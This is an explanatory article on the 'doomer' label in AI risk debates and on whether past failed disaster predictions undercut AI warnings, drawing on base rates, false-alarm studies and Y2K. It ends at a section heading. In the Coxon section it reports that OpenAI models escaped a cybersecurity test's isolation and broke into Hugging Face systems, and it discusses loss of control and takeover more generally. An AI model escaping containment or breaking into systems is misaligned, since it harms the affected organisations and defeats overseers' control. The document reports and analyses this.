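# The "doomer" label and the argument from failed predictions against AI risk researchers

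## Who is called a doomer, and what the label implies

In the debate over artificial intelligence, a *doomer* is a person who thinks that advanced AI may cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. The label is mostly dismissive, though some people accept it for themselves. Critics apply it above all to AI risk researchers, who study or warn of severe harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. People who use the label often argue that earlier predictions of disaster, from the population alarms of the 1960s to the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000, turned out wrong, so predictions of AI disaster probably will too. People also use the label as a dismissal without making this argument.

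### The Coxon resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, announced on X that he had left Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He had spent three years, most of them at Anthropic's rival OpenAI, on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a very large body of text. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives in a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans and can improve itself. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes the claim that most coverage repeated, that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Within an hour and a half Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger leads research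 there on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system's aims and behaviour to match what people want.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, pointed out that none of this was new. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risk, and put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he made nearly the same complaint as Coxon in a post that drew 6.1 million views. Coxon's post passed 100 million within days. Lichtenberg thinks timing explains most of the difference, because by September 2026 large majorities of Americans already opposed new data centres near them and worried about their electricity bills. He also warns against treating the view count as evidence, because repetition alone can make claims seem plausible. Timur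 Kuran and Cass Sunstein call this process an availability cascade, and it spreads true warnings as readily as false ones.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, answered within two days. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) defended Coxon against people who had misstated how long he worked at Anthropic and portrayed him, without real evidence, as a Democratic operative. Marcus accepted Coxon as a witness to what staff at the two companies think, but rejected the forecast. He argued that even if a superintelligent system existed and wanted to take over, someone would still have to explain how that would lead to the death of every human. Marcus has never seen anyone in Coxon's camp do that with any sophistication. The best attempt he knows is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky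 and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but he found that part of the book weak.

The science writer Philip Ball, in Prospect, was less concerned with the number than with who had chosen the subject. He argues that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate for years, and that journalists treat its insiders with awe but label other experts "sceptics". Ball does think AI causes harm, and he lists lost jobs, stolen intellectual property, energy-hungry data centres and the power that a few companies are amassing. He also quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, as saying that rules built around a future fantasy overlook where power lies today.

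Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* describes a milder disagreement among network security professionals. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the isolation of a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Coxon said incidents like this one had helped spur him to speak out. Artem Dinaburg of the security firm Trail of Bits describes what has happened so far as security incidents, and thinks better security practice is the more attainable place to start. But he would not predict the future, and he admits that alignment looks much harder than his own work.

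### What AI risk researchers claim

The extinction warnings that made the headlines are about AI systems that do not exist yet. Coxon told CNN that there is no risk of extinction right now, because current models are not intelligent enough to outsmart people on that scale. Hubinger said much the same of present models in a follow-up post, which HuffPost Greece's *Πάνω από 10% η πιθανότητα η ΑΙ να «σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* (2026) embeds. He worries about a superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces the next, stronger AI systems. He says this process is running faster than Anthropic had expected.

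Loss of control is a wider claim. It means that people can no longer correct or stop the systems they have built, which could lead to extinction or something less severe. Coxon's shortest deadline is for loss of control. He told the Wall Street Journal that in the more aggressive scenarios, things could be out of control by the end of 2027. Misuse is a separate risk, in which a person with bad intentions uses a capable AI to do harm. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that he worried about misuse for large-scale disinformation and offensive cyberattacks. Ball considers the extinction story a distraction but accepts that malicious users could do great damage with AI.

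People called doomers also differ in how sure they are of disaster. Hubinger, who puts the risk at "more than 10%", could still think humanity will probably survive. Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". Yudkowsky and Soares are far more confident of disaster, as their title shows, but only if someone builds superintelligence. In the famous sentence, Coxon gives no probability and reports what other people believe could happen.

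Some critics think the percentages are worth very little. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* likens them to late-night dormitory talk, in which people put numbers on events they have no framework for estimating. The complaint is fair as far as precision goes, because nobody has a record of past superintelligences from which to compute a frequency, and each figure summarizes somebody's judgment. The figures still show that a researcher at 10% and a researcher at 90% hold different views. The article is also wary of dismissing AI risk as one more scare from the industry, a reflex it saw mostly among left-leaning critics.

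### Where the word came from

The word "doomer" is older than the AI debate. In the 2000s, people used it on internet forums about peak oil, the idea that world oil production would soon reach a maximum and then decline. A doomer was someone who expected industrial society to collapse along with oil production, and some happily used the name for themselves. In 2018, users of the message board 4chan drew "the Doomer", a cartoon young man with a beanie and a cigarette who has given up on the future, and the word became slang for general despair. In debates about climate change, it came to mean someone who thinks it is too late to act. The climate scientist Michael Mann attacked that attitude as "doomism" in his 2021 book *The New Climate War*.

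In climate debates and in slang, a doomer is someone who has stopped trying. The word is an odd fit for most AI risk researchers, who spend their time asking for pauses, treaties and laws. They would have little reason to do this if they thought the outcome was settled.

By the spring of 2023, "doomer" had acquired its AI sense. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks, had just published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in the training of powerful models, and Yudkowsky had written in *TIME* that governments should be willing to destroy rogue data centres by airstrike. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher on technology and the press, collected the reactions in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called the rhetoric of AI doomers "dangerous and unethical" and compared AI doomism to an apocalyptic religion.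 On 2 April, Marcus asked whether he counted as a doomer, since he doubted robots would take over but feared that AI-generated misinformation would undermine democracy. Weiss-Blatt thought he did not, and by 2026 Marcus was applying the word to other people.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in a 2025 podcast interview that being called a doomer makes him very angry. Others have stopped objecting to the label. In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, who takes AI risk seriously, published *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, a reply to the psychologist's arguments against superintelligence. When he had to supply a missing subject in a quotation from Pinker, he wrote "Doomer scenarios" in brackets.

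### One word for many estimates, and for a mood

Weiss-Blatt's article contains one of the few attempts to define an AI doomer, and her definition shows what the label implies about people who adopt it. She wrote that a doomer makes up scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity, offers no evidence for them, and has seen or read too much science fiction. In her account, a doomer also says that AI's godlike power is a reason to stop it, believes that only he and a chosen few can do so, and asks frightened people for financial support. The policy analyst Adam Thierer added a seventh criterion, that doomers ignore trade-offs. Weiss-Blatt judged that Yudkowsky and Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, met all seven.

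Because this definition has "fake" in its first line, nobody can be a doomer and be right. "The doomers are wrong" is then true by definition and is not evidence about AI. The list also mixes claims that one could check, such as whether there is evidence for the scenario, with remarks about taste and self-importance. In practice, few people who use the word apply all seven tests. Weiss-Blatt's own survey of influential doomers starts with Altman, who was selling the technology, and goes on to Yudkowsky, who wanted it shut down.

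The merging goes further in politics. In *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*, Bove (2026) describes the doomer mindset as the view that unconstrained AI will do humanity more harm than good. A person can hold that view because of concerns about jobs or schooling, without ever thinking about extinction. Bove was reporting on a Davos talk by David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, who spoke of a "fit of pessimism" and a "self-inflicted injury". He cited Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on building data centres and a count of 1,200 state AI laws.

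The word "pessimism" describes a mood. A listener who takes a warning as a sign of the speaker's gloom can tell them to cheer up without asking whether Hubinger is right that no plan exists for aligning a superintelligence. Temperament can still be relevant. When an estimate rests on judgment instead of data, it is reasonable to ask whether the person making it tends to expect the worst. But that has to be asked about each person individually, and the same concern about temperament applies to cheerful people with low estimates.

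### The claim about motive

Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, reports an August 2025 post in which Sacks declared the doomer narratives wrong. In November he wrote on X that Americans distrust AI because a "Doomer Industrial Complex" has spent about $1 billion persuading them to. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, sets out his case. Sacks relied on Weiss-Blatt, who has documented hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to it. She traces much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct giving to wherever it does the most good. They include Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the FTX exchange. By her account, Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest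 donor. As proof that the money had worked, Sacks pointed to a survey in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% of Americans.

A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy answered that AI has enormous potential and also poses unprecedented risks, and that the foundation funds nonpartisan work on managing them. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied to Roytburg more pointedly. He argued that the groups on Weiss-Blatt's map are university labs, non-profits and blogs that share a vocabulary but do not necessarily coordinate. He added that most people worry about AI causing cheating, bias and lost jobs, not about the dangers the billionaires discuss, and that a risk can't be dismissed because some rich people take it seriously.

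Adelstein has the stronger argument about public opinion. The survey compares two countries that differ in many ways besides Open Philanthropy's budget, and it has no data from before the money arrived. If donors had shaped public opinion, one would expect extinction to be the most common complaint. But the polls that Lichtenberg collected in 2026 were mostly about data centres, and 77% of respondents in one of them worried about electricity rates. Sacks does have a point about independence, though, because a reporter who quotes three organisations with the same funder does not have three independent sources.

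Coxon faced the same charge. *Follow the Power*, an article in the partisan newsletter Amuse on X, takes up Sacks's remarks and gives a timeline. It says the Wall Street Journal's story appeared about 18 minutes before Coxon's thread, and that three professional advocates for AI regulation or safety shared the thread within 15 minutes. It adds that a fund associated with Tallinn supports some of the groups involved, and that Tallinn led an investment round in Anthropic in 2021. The newsletter concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone's post. Later, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*, the news site Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm with clients in AI safety had helped arrange Coxon's interviews. Coxon had told Fox News that he had not worked with any third parties.

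If Pirate Wires is right, that answer is a reason to doubt Coxon's candour, and his campaign was less spontaneous than it looked. Coxon says in Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* that he decided on his own to leave, then asked friends and people in the AI safety community for advice. Money doesn't explain his conduct well, since Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he left after four months and that Anthropic staff need six for their first shares to vest. Pirate Wires did not dispute what he said about the risk.

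Critics also disagree about who benefits from doomers' warnings. Sacks says doomers hold American industry back. Marcus says every warning that AI will kill everyone brings that industry more investment, and that a decade of such warnings has, on balance, made the leading companies richer and more powerful. Some of Coxon's opponents combine the two ideas, saying that rules only the biggest companies can afford to meet would slow the field while protecting those companies.

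There is some evidence for the claim that the warnings are marketing. Altman has described the bad outcome of AI, which his own company sells, as "lights out for all of us." In 2023 Brian Merchant argued in the *Los Angeles Times* that such warnings suit OpenAI, because customers are paying for the power they describe. Amodei, who also runs a company that sells AI, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Such people profit from AI's reputation for power, which is a reason to discount their statements.

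How large the discount should be depends on whether "marketing" describes the intention behind the warnings or their effect. The claim that they are intended as marketing fits the September episode badly. Coxon wrote that executives tone their fears down for the press and voice them in private, which is the reverse of what a sales campaign would need, and Hall remarked that no public relations team would have approved Hubinger's post. The claim that the warnings work as marketing is more plausible, and it does not require anyone to be lying. Marcus thinks there is good reason to believe that at least some of the companies mean what they say, and that saying it has helped to make them rich.

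### Terms for judging a warning

Weiss-Blatt ended her 2023 article by asking whether the doomers would ever admit they were wrong if the catastrophe didn't come, and she answered no. Critics who call a warning *alarmism* mean that it exaggerates a danger, by mistake or for gain. The *failed-prediction argument* is that a present warning is probably wrong because earlier warnings were wrong.

Suppose an engineer warns that a bridge will fall within the year, the town repairs it, and it stands. If it would have stood without the repair, the warning was a *false alarm*. If it would have fallen, the result is an *averted harm*, which can look the same to drivers afterwards. A councillor deciding how far to trust the next warning might collect earlier warnings about bridges. That collection is a *reference class*, and the share of its cases that turned out a given way is a *base rate*. The base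 rate can change a good deal depending on whether the councillor counts warnings about all bridges or only this engineer's warnings. If drivers ignore the next closure because the last one seemed needless, that is the *cry-wolf effect*.

A *prediction* is a claim about what will happen. A *projection* is a claim about what will happen if certain inputs hold, such as a given volume of traffic. A *scenario* is a set of such inputs, not a forecast. Hubinger's figure is a prediction with a probability. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is closer to a projection, since it depends on somebody building the machine.

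## How the argument from failed predictions works

James A. Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes a blunt version of the failed-prediction argument in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*. He calls the idea that AI threatens the human race nonsense and says it follows "a series of panics, all of which have proven to be wrong". He writes that the *New Republic* announced an age of famine in 1964, but an age of obesity came instead. He also notes that some writers in the early 1970s thought the earth could not sustain 4 billion people, and it now holds 8 billion. His other examples include a 2019 pandemic forecast, peak oil, the energy crisis, "extinction rebellions" and the zombie apocalypse.

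Lewis doesn't lay his reasoning out step by step, but it needs these steps:

1. People have often warned of a coming catastrophe.
2. All of those warnings were wrong.
3. The warning about AI is a warning of the same kind.
4. Therefore the warning about AI is wrong.

Lewis treats the conclusion as certain. He writes that the question is not whether the people who warn about AI are right, "since they are not", and spends most of the essay on why they say such things. But no run of failures, however long, can make the next one certain. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard formula for someone who starts with no idea how often a thing happens. After *n* failures in a row, it puts the chance of a success next time at 1 in *n* + 2. Eight failed warnings would therefore leave a 10% chance that the ninth is right, roughly Evan Hubinger's estimate for AI. The rule is crude, since nobody starts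 out that ignorant and warnings aren't interchangeable. Still, a person can accept Lewis's whole list and keep an estimate that most people would find alarming.

Most people who use the argument probably mean something weaker, that the AI warning is *probably* wrong. That version deserves the closer look.

### What makes a warning wrong

The population forecasts Lewis mentions did fail, including those in Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*. Some of his other examples don't belong on the list. Extinction Rebellion is a protest movement, the zombie apocalypse is a film genre, and the energy crisis did happen, in the 1970s, when oil prices shot up. Lewis also includes a pundit who in 2019 expected tens of millions of rapid deaths from the next pandemic. He counts this as wrong because Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years, but a reader who had ignored the pundit would still have been badly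 prepared.

Lewis makes one exception. He thinks global nuclear war is the only technology-made danger that has ever posed an existential threat. No nuclear war happened, so by the test he applies to famine and overpopulation, the people who warned of one were wrong too. He exempts them because he has looked at how the harm would come about. Thousands of warheads, on missiles that needed less than 40 minutes to reach their targets, would have killed hundreds of millions of people. This is a sensible way to judge a warning and doesn't depend on the record of earlier warnings, but he doesn't apply it to AI.

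The nuclear case also shows that a warning can be right even if the harm never happens. A danger with a 10% chance of happening will not happen nine times out of ten, so an estimate of 10% may be correct even when nothing happens. Sometimes people also act on a warning, as programmers did before Y2K, and their work may be the reason the harm didn't happen.

### How a list of failures comes about

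Suppose that half of all warnings are false alarms. Suppose also that a false alarm has a 90% chance of ending up on a list of failed predictions, because it makes a good story, while any other warning has a 10% chance of ending up there through a mistake or a lazy retelling. Out of 100 warnings, the list would include 45 of the 50 false alarms and 5 of the other 50. False alarms would make up 90% of the list, although they are only 50% of all warnings.

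The odds of failure on the list equal the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the two chances, here 0.9 to 0.1, or nine. If only 20% of warnings were false alarms, 69% of the list would still be failures. If 90% were, 99% of the list would be failures. Estimating the base rate from such a list requires knowing the ratio, which nobody who offers a list of failed predictions reports.

There are reasons to think the ratio is well above one. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, observed that people remember experts who were humiliatingly wrong more vividly than experts who warned of something and helped to prevent it. Another added that people mistake prevented harms for humiliating errors, and gave the ozone layer and Y2K as examples. An AI risk researcher can introduce the opposite bias by collecting ignored warnings, such as those about tobacco or lead in petrol. The resulting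 list of successes would be just as useless for estimating a base rate.

A fairer method is to draw up the list before anyone knows how the cases turned out. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes a book by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University that comes close to this. Mazur took 31 health scares about technology between 1948 and 1971, which Edward Lawless had already catalogued because they were public controversies, and judged them a generation later with better science. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing ordinary work at orthodox institutions proved true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. The base rate therefore depended on who was warning, even within one kind of danger and one period. AI risk is hard to place on this scale because Geoffrey Hinton has the standing of an orthodox scientist, but the warnings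 that spread most widely come in open letters, popular books and posts on X.

### Checking the critics' own examples

Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner started instead from cases that critics had already put forward as false alarms. They wanted to test the critics' complaint that the precautionary principle leads governments to regulate harmless things. Under this principle, authorities may act against a suspected danger before the science is settled. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of a 2013 report for the European Environment Agency, they describe how they searched for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", followed up references, and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks.

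They ended up with 88 cases, most of them from a handful of sources. One was the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, which blames many of the scares it lists on environmental and consumer groups. People looking for false alarms had collected these cases, so one would expect many of them to be false alarms.

For each case, the two authors looked first at reviews by international bodies, then at national agencies, then at journal articles. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if it met two conditions. Regulators had to have acted on the suspected risk, and later evidence had to show with "high confidence", which they set at 67% or more, that the risk was not there. This is how the 88 cases came out:

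| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Radon in houses, damage to the ozone layer |
| Still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones, breast implants |
| No regulator acted | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer, MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin, swine flu in 1976 |

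The other two genuine false alarms were American regulators' long reluctance to approve food irradiation and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize as a precaution against a crop disease that came back much weaker than expected.

Four out of 88 is less than 5%, and Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. But the number depends heavily on their definition. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was a false alarm in any ordinary sense, and it frightened many British parents out of vaccinating their children, but it isn't among the four because no regulator restricted the vaccine. The 32 undecided cases aren't counted as false alarms either, although some of those dangers may turn out not to exist. If every undecided case and every case without regulation were a false alarm, the total would be 47 of 88, or 53%. That is surely too high, but the same table can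 give anything from 5% to 53%, depending on how one counts.

Hansen and Tickner's commitment to precaution probably pulled their figure towards the bottom of that range. The European Environment Agency presents *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), which includes their review, as an illustration of how damaging it is to neglect the precautionary principle. Hansen and Tickner require strong evidence to call a danger absent but less to call one real. They count acid rain as a real risk because it damaged some sensitive high-altitude forests, although the American assessment they cite found that most forest ecosystems were not known to be harmed at the time. *Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) responded to an earlier version of the review. Cox thought counting the cases was an excellent idea, but objected that the review used questionable criteria and labelled many highly uncertain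 risks as "real". Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they printed the full list so that others could try.

Some of the result holds despite this objection. The critics' lists of unfounded scares included air pollution, the lung cancer risk from second-hand smoke and the destruction of the ozone layer, which are not false alarms under any definition. People who compile failed warnings do include real dangers, so a reader can't assume that an item on such a list has been checked.

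The swine flu case shows the harm a false alarm can do. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a flu strain similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. Until then, a new strain had always led to a major epidemic. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country, and about 40 million people were vaccinated. The epidemic never came, and by mid-December the authorities had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was more common among vaccinated people, and officials suspended the programme. Hansen and Tickner nonetheless think it isn't obvious, even in hindsight, that Ford's decision was wrong, given what scientists believed at the time. They do fault the officials for shutting out dissent. The committee never properly discussed one adviser's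 suggestion to make the vaccine and store it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic.

### The coffeepocalypse

In 2024 Alexander wrote an essay on Astral Codex Ten about a version of the argument that uses a single case: people once feared coffee, and coffee turned out to be fine, so AI will be fine too. He called it the coffeepocalypse and admitted he could not understand how intelligent people found it convincing. He compared it to arguing that because someone once wrongly thought halibut weren't fish, AI is also a kind of fish.

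Alexander looks for a better argument behind the coffee story. People may mean that most technologies don't go wrong, but they also cite overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. They may mean that predictions of the end of the world always fail, but the overpopulation forecasts were about many deaths, not everyone's. Alexander adds that plenty of predictions of mass death have come true, and names the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. Or the story may be meant to remind listeners of other panics they have lived through. He says that could be a good argument if someone had shown that needless panics are more common than ignored dangers. Nobody has, and he suspects that it may be impossible.

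Alexander then asked the same question about an argument from his own side. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, likes to tell how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the prospect of nuclear chain reactions less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander had thought this a helpful warning against being too sure that superintelligence is impossible. But it has the same form as the coffee story. Somebody was once wrong to call something impossible, so perhaps people are wrong to call superintelligence impossible. He could not find a difference that would justify Russell's example, and said that one case shouldn't prove anything, even weakly. For example, a person who expects to lose the lottery doesn't have to reconsider because somebody once won it.

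The essay's most useful point is that an example found by searching for cases that favour a conclusion is almost no evidence for it, because there was bound to be one. The same example would count for a little if it had been drawn at random. Alexander doubts that even a random draw would matter much, since there is far more direct evidence about whether a particular thing is dangerous. That may be too strong. A good base rate is worth having when the direct evidence is as thin as it is for superintelligence, though the coffee story doesn't provide one.

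His readers offered better arguments than the one he attacked. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten proposed that the rule people actually use is that most threats don't come true when the people describing them stand to gain from being believed. This rule groups threats by a relevant feature, and it fits much everyday experience with salesmen. But applying it to AI requires showing that the people giving the warnings gain from them, and the evidence for that is mixed at best. Jacob Coxon, for example, left Anthropic before his first shares vested.

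Other commenters thought the argument was aimed at experts, or at long-range forecasts in general. One pointed out that an acquaintance would reject all three of Alexander's examples of true prophecies, because nobody had foreseen those disasters far enough ahead. Another concluded that big events are usually unpredicted, so a prediction of AI doom should make doom seem *less* likely. This last step goes too far, because a forecaster can be unreliable without being worse than chance. But the point about distance is good, because a warning about something that may be decades away, from people with no record of getting such things right, starts with little credibility.

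The blogger algon33 attacked the examples instead. In an October 2025 post, he argued that the people who feared change had mostly been right about its effects. He wrote that coffee houses did breed revolution, machines did put textile workers out of work, and books did make people worse at memorising. He thinks the changes were worth it anyway, and concedes that the worst fears did not come true. But he judges the predictions generously. People feared that coffee houses would wreck the social order, and if a few revolutions prove them right, very few warnings will ever count as wrong. His post still weakens the list of examples, because an item like "they were afraid of the loom" leaves out what people feared the loom would do.

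### A pattern behind the stories

Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes about industry and society, has a much better argument than the coffee story. His April 2026 Palladium article, *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, tries to explain why modern societies keep producing stories in which technology destroys civilisation.

Landau-Taylor traces fears of civilisation's end to the 1860s, when intellectuals worried that Britain's industrial civilisation would die once the coal ran out. The public took almost no notice. Popular fear came after the First World War, when writers and politicians decided that ever stronger weapons would destroy civilisation. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, the former British prime minister, told Parliament that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Since then, by Landau-Taylor's account, the feared cause has changed every few decades, from nuclear fallout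 to overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution, nuclear winter, global warming and now AI.

Each popular story, he says, develops in much the same way. Thinkers first describe something that really would end civilisation if it went far enough, and their logic is usually sound. Some of them then vividly describe it happening within a decade or two. This requires much looser assumptions, which the careful thinkers acknowledge. Journalists, activists and novelists drop the caveats. The public waits for 20 or 30 years and then loses interest, usually without anyone having refuted the original idea. The weak point is always the step from showing that something is possible to predicting that it will happen soon.

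This improves on Lewis's argument because it gives a reason why such stories would spread whether or not they were true, and doesn't depend on counting failures. If a smoke alarm goes off every evening, hearing it tonight is no evidence that there is a fire or that the house is safe. Suppose that a popular story of AI doom would arise with a probability of 90% if the danger were real and 80% if it were not. Someone who began at 10% should then move only to about 11% on learning that millions of people believe the story. But the story's popularity gives them no reason to move below 10%.

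Landau-Taylor accepts this. He writes that one should judge each prediction on its own reasoning, and that technology's destructive power does grow over time. He asks for a complete argument that justifies every step. Gary Marcus asks much the same of people who forecast extinction.

Some of Landau-Taylor's examples fit his pattern poorly. Baldwin's war came seven years later and brought the bombing of cities he had feared, though civilisation survived it. Landau-Taylor credits people in the 1930s with foreseeing the form terror bombing would take. He also counts pollution among the apocalypses that never arrived and says the normal operation of industry was perfectly able to deal with it, but in the same passage he says most wealthy countries mandated cleaner technology during the 1970s. If so, people who took the warnings seriously averted at least some of the harm, even if smog was never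 going to kill people on the scale of the films.

A real danger would also go through the same early stages. Thinkers would describe the extreme case, somebody would write a vivid scenario, and newspapers would simplify it. Only the ending would differ, and the popular fear of AI is a few years old, so its ending is not yet known. He says AI risk researchers rely on little more than a shared feeling about timing. His own answer is that the technology of 2026 "does not seem especially close", and he gives no measurement for that either.

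### How long a prophet may be wrong

Landau-Taylor's 20 or 30 years refers to how long the public's patience lasts. Stewart Brand, founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, raised the separate question of how long it should last when discussing Ehrlich's famine forecasts, which Brand had once believed. Catholic Counselors' *Better late than never, I suppose…* quotes him asking "How many years do you have to not have the world end" before concluding that the reason for expecting it was wrong.

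How much a quiet period should lower a forecast depends on how much of the probability the forecaster placed in the years that have passed. Suppose someone gives a danger a 30% chance of striking in the next 20 years, spread evenly, and a 70% chance of never striking. After 5 quiet years, a quarter of the 30% has been ruled out, which leaves 22.5% against the original 70%. Rescaling these to add up to 100% gives the danger a chance of 0.225 / 0.925, or about 24%, down from 30%.

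Suppose the same person put 90% of the probability into those first 5 years. Only 3 percentage points of the original 30% are left, and the new estimate is 0.03 / 0.73, or about 4%.

So the prophet with the even spread can fairly ask for patience. It takes nearly 12 quiet years to bring that estimate down to 15%, and it reaches zero only at the end of the 20. Meanwhile, the risk in each year rises slightly, from 1.5% at the start to about 1.6% after 5 quiet years, because the remaining risk is spread over fewer years. The prophet who was nearly sure it would happen in the next 5 years can't fairly ask for more time once those years have passed.

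The second kind of prophet often sets a new date. Going from 4% back to 30% takes new evidence that is ten times likelier to turn up if the danger is real than if it isn't. Without such evidence, the new date repeats the old forecast and ignores its failure. The NESS's *Ehrlich and the Collapse of Civilization* (2018) makes a similar point about Ehrlich, who was then calling collapse within decades a near certainty. Having been wrong before doesn't make him wrong now, but it is a reason for doubt, because he may be reasoning from the same false premises. For the same reason, the missed deadline counts much less against somebody else who reached a similar conclusion from different premises.

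The calculation assumes that nobody acted to prevent the harm. If somebody did, a year without it is weak evidence that there was nothing to fear. It also has to be clear when to start counting the years. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that everyone will die *if* somebody builds superintelligence. A year in which nobody builds it neither supports nor undermines that claim, though it does test any prediction that superintelligence would exist by now. Landau-Taylor correctly points out that forecasters who speak only of possible scenarios are never publicly proven wrong, so their records can't show that they are reliable.

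### Why no extinction warning is ever confirmed

If a warning of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it. Any list of extinction warnings that people can read will therefore contain only failures, whether such warnings are nearly always baseless or often sound.

Suppose someone on each of a thousand inhabited planets once warned of extinction. Whether the warning was right on 10 planets or on 500, historians on the surviving planets will report that such warnings have always failed. A historian with only one planet's record can't tell from it whether 10 or 500 of the warnings were right.

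A critic could reply that if humanity has outlived dozens of serious extinction warnings, it seems unlikely that each carried a high risk. Philosophers disagree about how strong this reasoning is, because nobody would have been alive to observe an extinction. Even if the reasoning is sound, it limits only the average risk behind past warnings, and a new danger may not resemble the average.

None of this applies to warnings of lesser disasters, such as famine, flooded cities and pandemics, which leave survivors who can compare the forecast with the event. Most of the entries on Lewis's list are of this kind. An extinction warning also becomes easier to judge when it includes steps that people would live to see. Ehrlich's readers could check whether the famines had come by the end of the 1970s. AI risk researchers make similar claims when they say that systems will reach a certain ability by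 a certain year, or will begin to slip out of their developers' control in small ways before large ones.

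## Y2K: a warning that was acted on

The Critic's *AI is the end nigh* (2023), published a few months after the open letter asking for a pause in AI training, answered the extinction warnings with the story of the millennium bug. As the year 2000 approached, people predicted that power plants, banks and planes would fail, and John Hamre, the US deputy defence secretary, expected "nasty surprises around the globe", but none came. The article adds that countries that had invested nothing fared about as well as those that had invested millions. According to the article, people have since moved from fearing stupid computers to fearing clever ones, with the same hysteria.

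Almost everyone agrees that little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and the programmers who had spent years on the problem say their work was the reason. The argument depends on the claim about spending, because the programmers are wrong if countries that did no work came through just as well.

### The fault and its repair

Computer storage was expensive in the 1960s, so programmers saved space by writing 1950 as 50. They kept doing this after storage became cheaper, mainly because they didn't expect their programs to still be running in 2000. Robert Bemer, a computer scientist, urged caution in print about two-digit years as early as 1971.

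In *New Initials, Old Issues*, Loeb (2026) gives the example of a program that calculates the age of someone born in 1950. In 1999 it subtracts 50 from 99 and gets the right age, 49. In 2000 it subtracts 50 from 00 and gets −50. The program might then carry on anyway, store the wrong number and spread it to other records, or stop. Loeb says it was almost impossible to predict which of these a given system would do.

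Date comparisons went wrong in the same way. A program that read only the last two digits of the year would treat a bank card expiring in 00 as if it had expired long before one expiring in 97. Such faults appeared years before 2000 in systems that had to handle future dates. In *What Really Happened in Y2K*, the software engineer Martyn Thomas (2017) mentions an insurer that sent renewals running from 1996 to 1900. Some programmers had also used 99 to mark the end of a file, and others forgot that 2000 was a leap year.

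The most exposed systems were those that constantly calculate with dates, such as payroll, banking, insurance and benefits. Many personal computers would also have reset their clocks to 1980. The worst fears concerned embedded systems, the chips inside lifts, factory controllers and power stations. A British government estimate put their number at about 7 billion worldwide in 1996, but many don't use the date. When the food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers, 10% had a function that used dates, and 4% of those, about three controllers, had a fault.

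Programmers knew how to repair the fault. They could expand every year to four digits, which was thorough but expensive. They could instead have the program read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999, which was cheaper but would fail again later. Owners could also buy a new system. Engineers tested repairs by setting the system clock forward to just before midnight on 31 December 1999 and watching what happened.

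### What it cost, and what broke anyway

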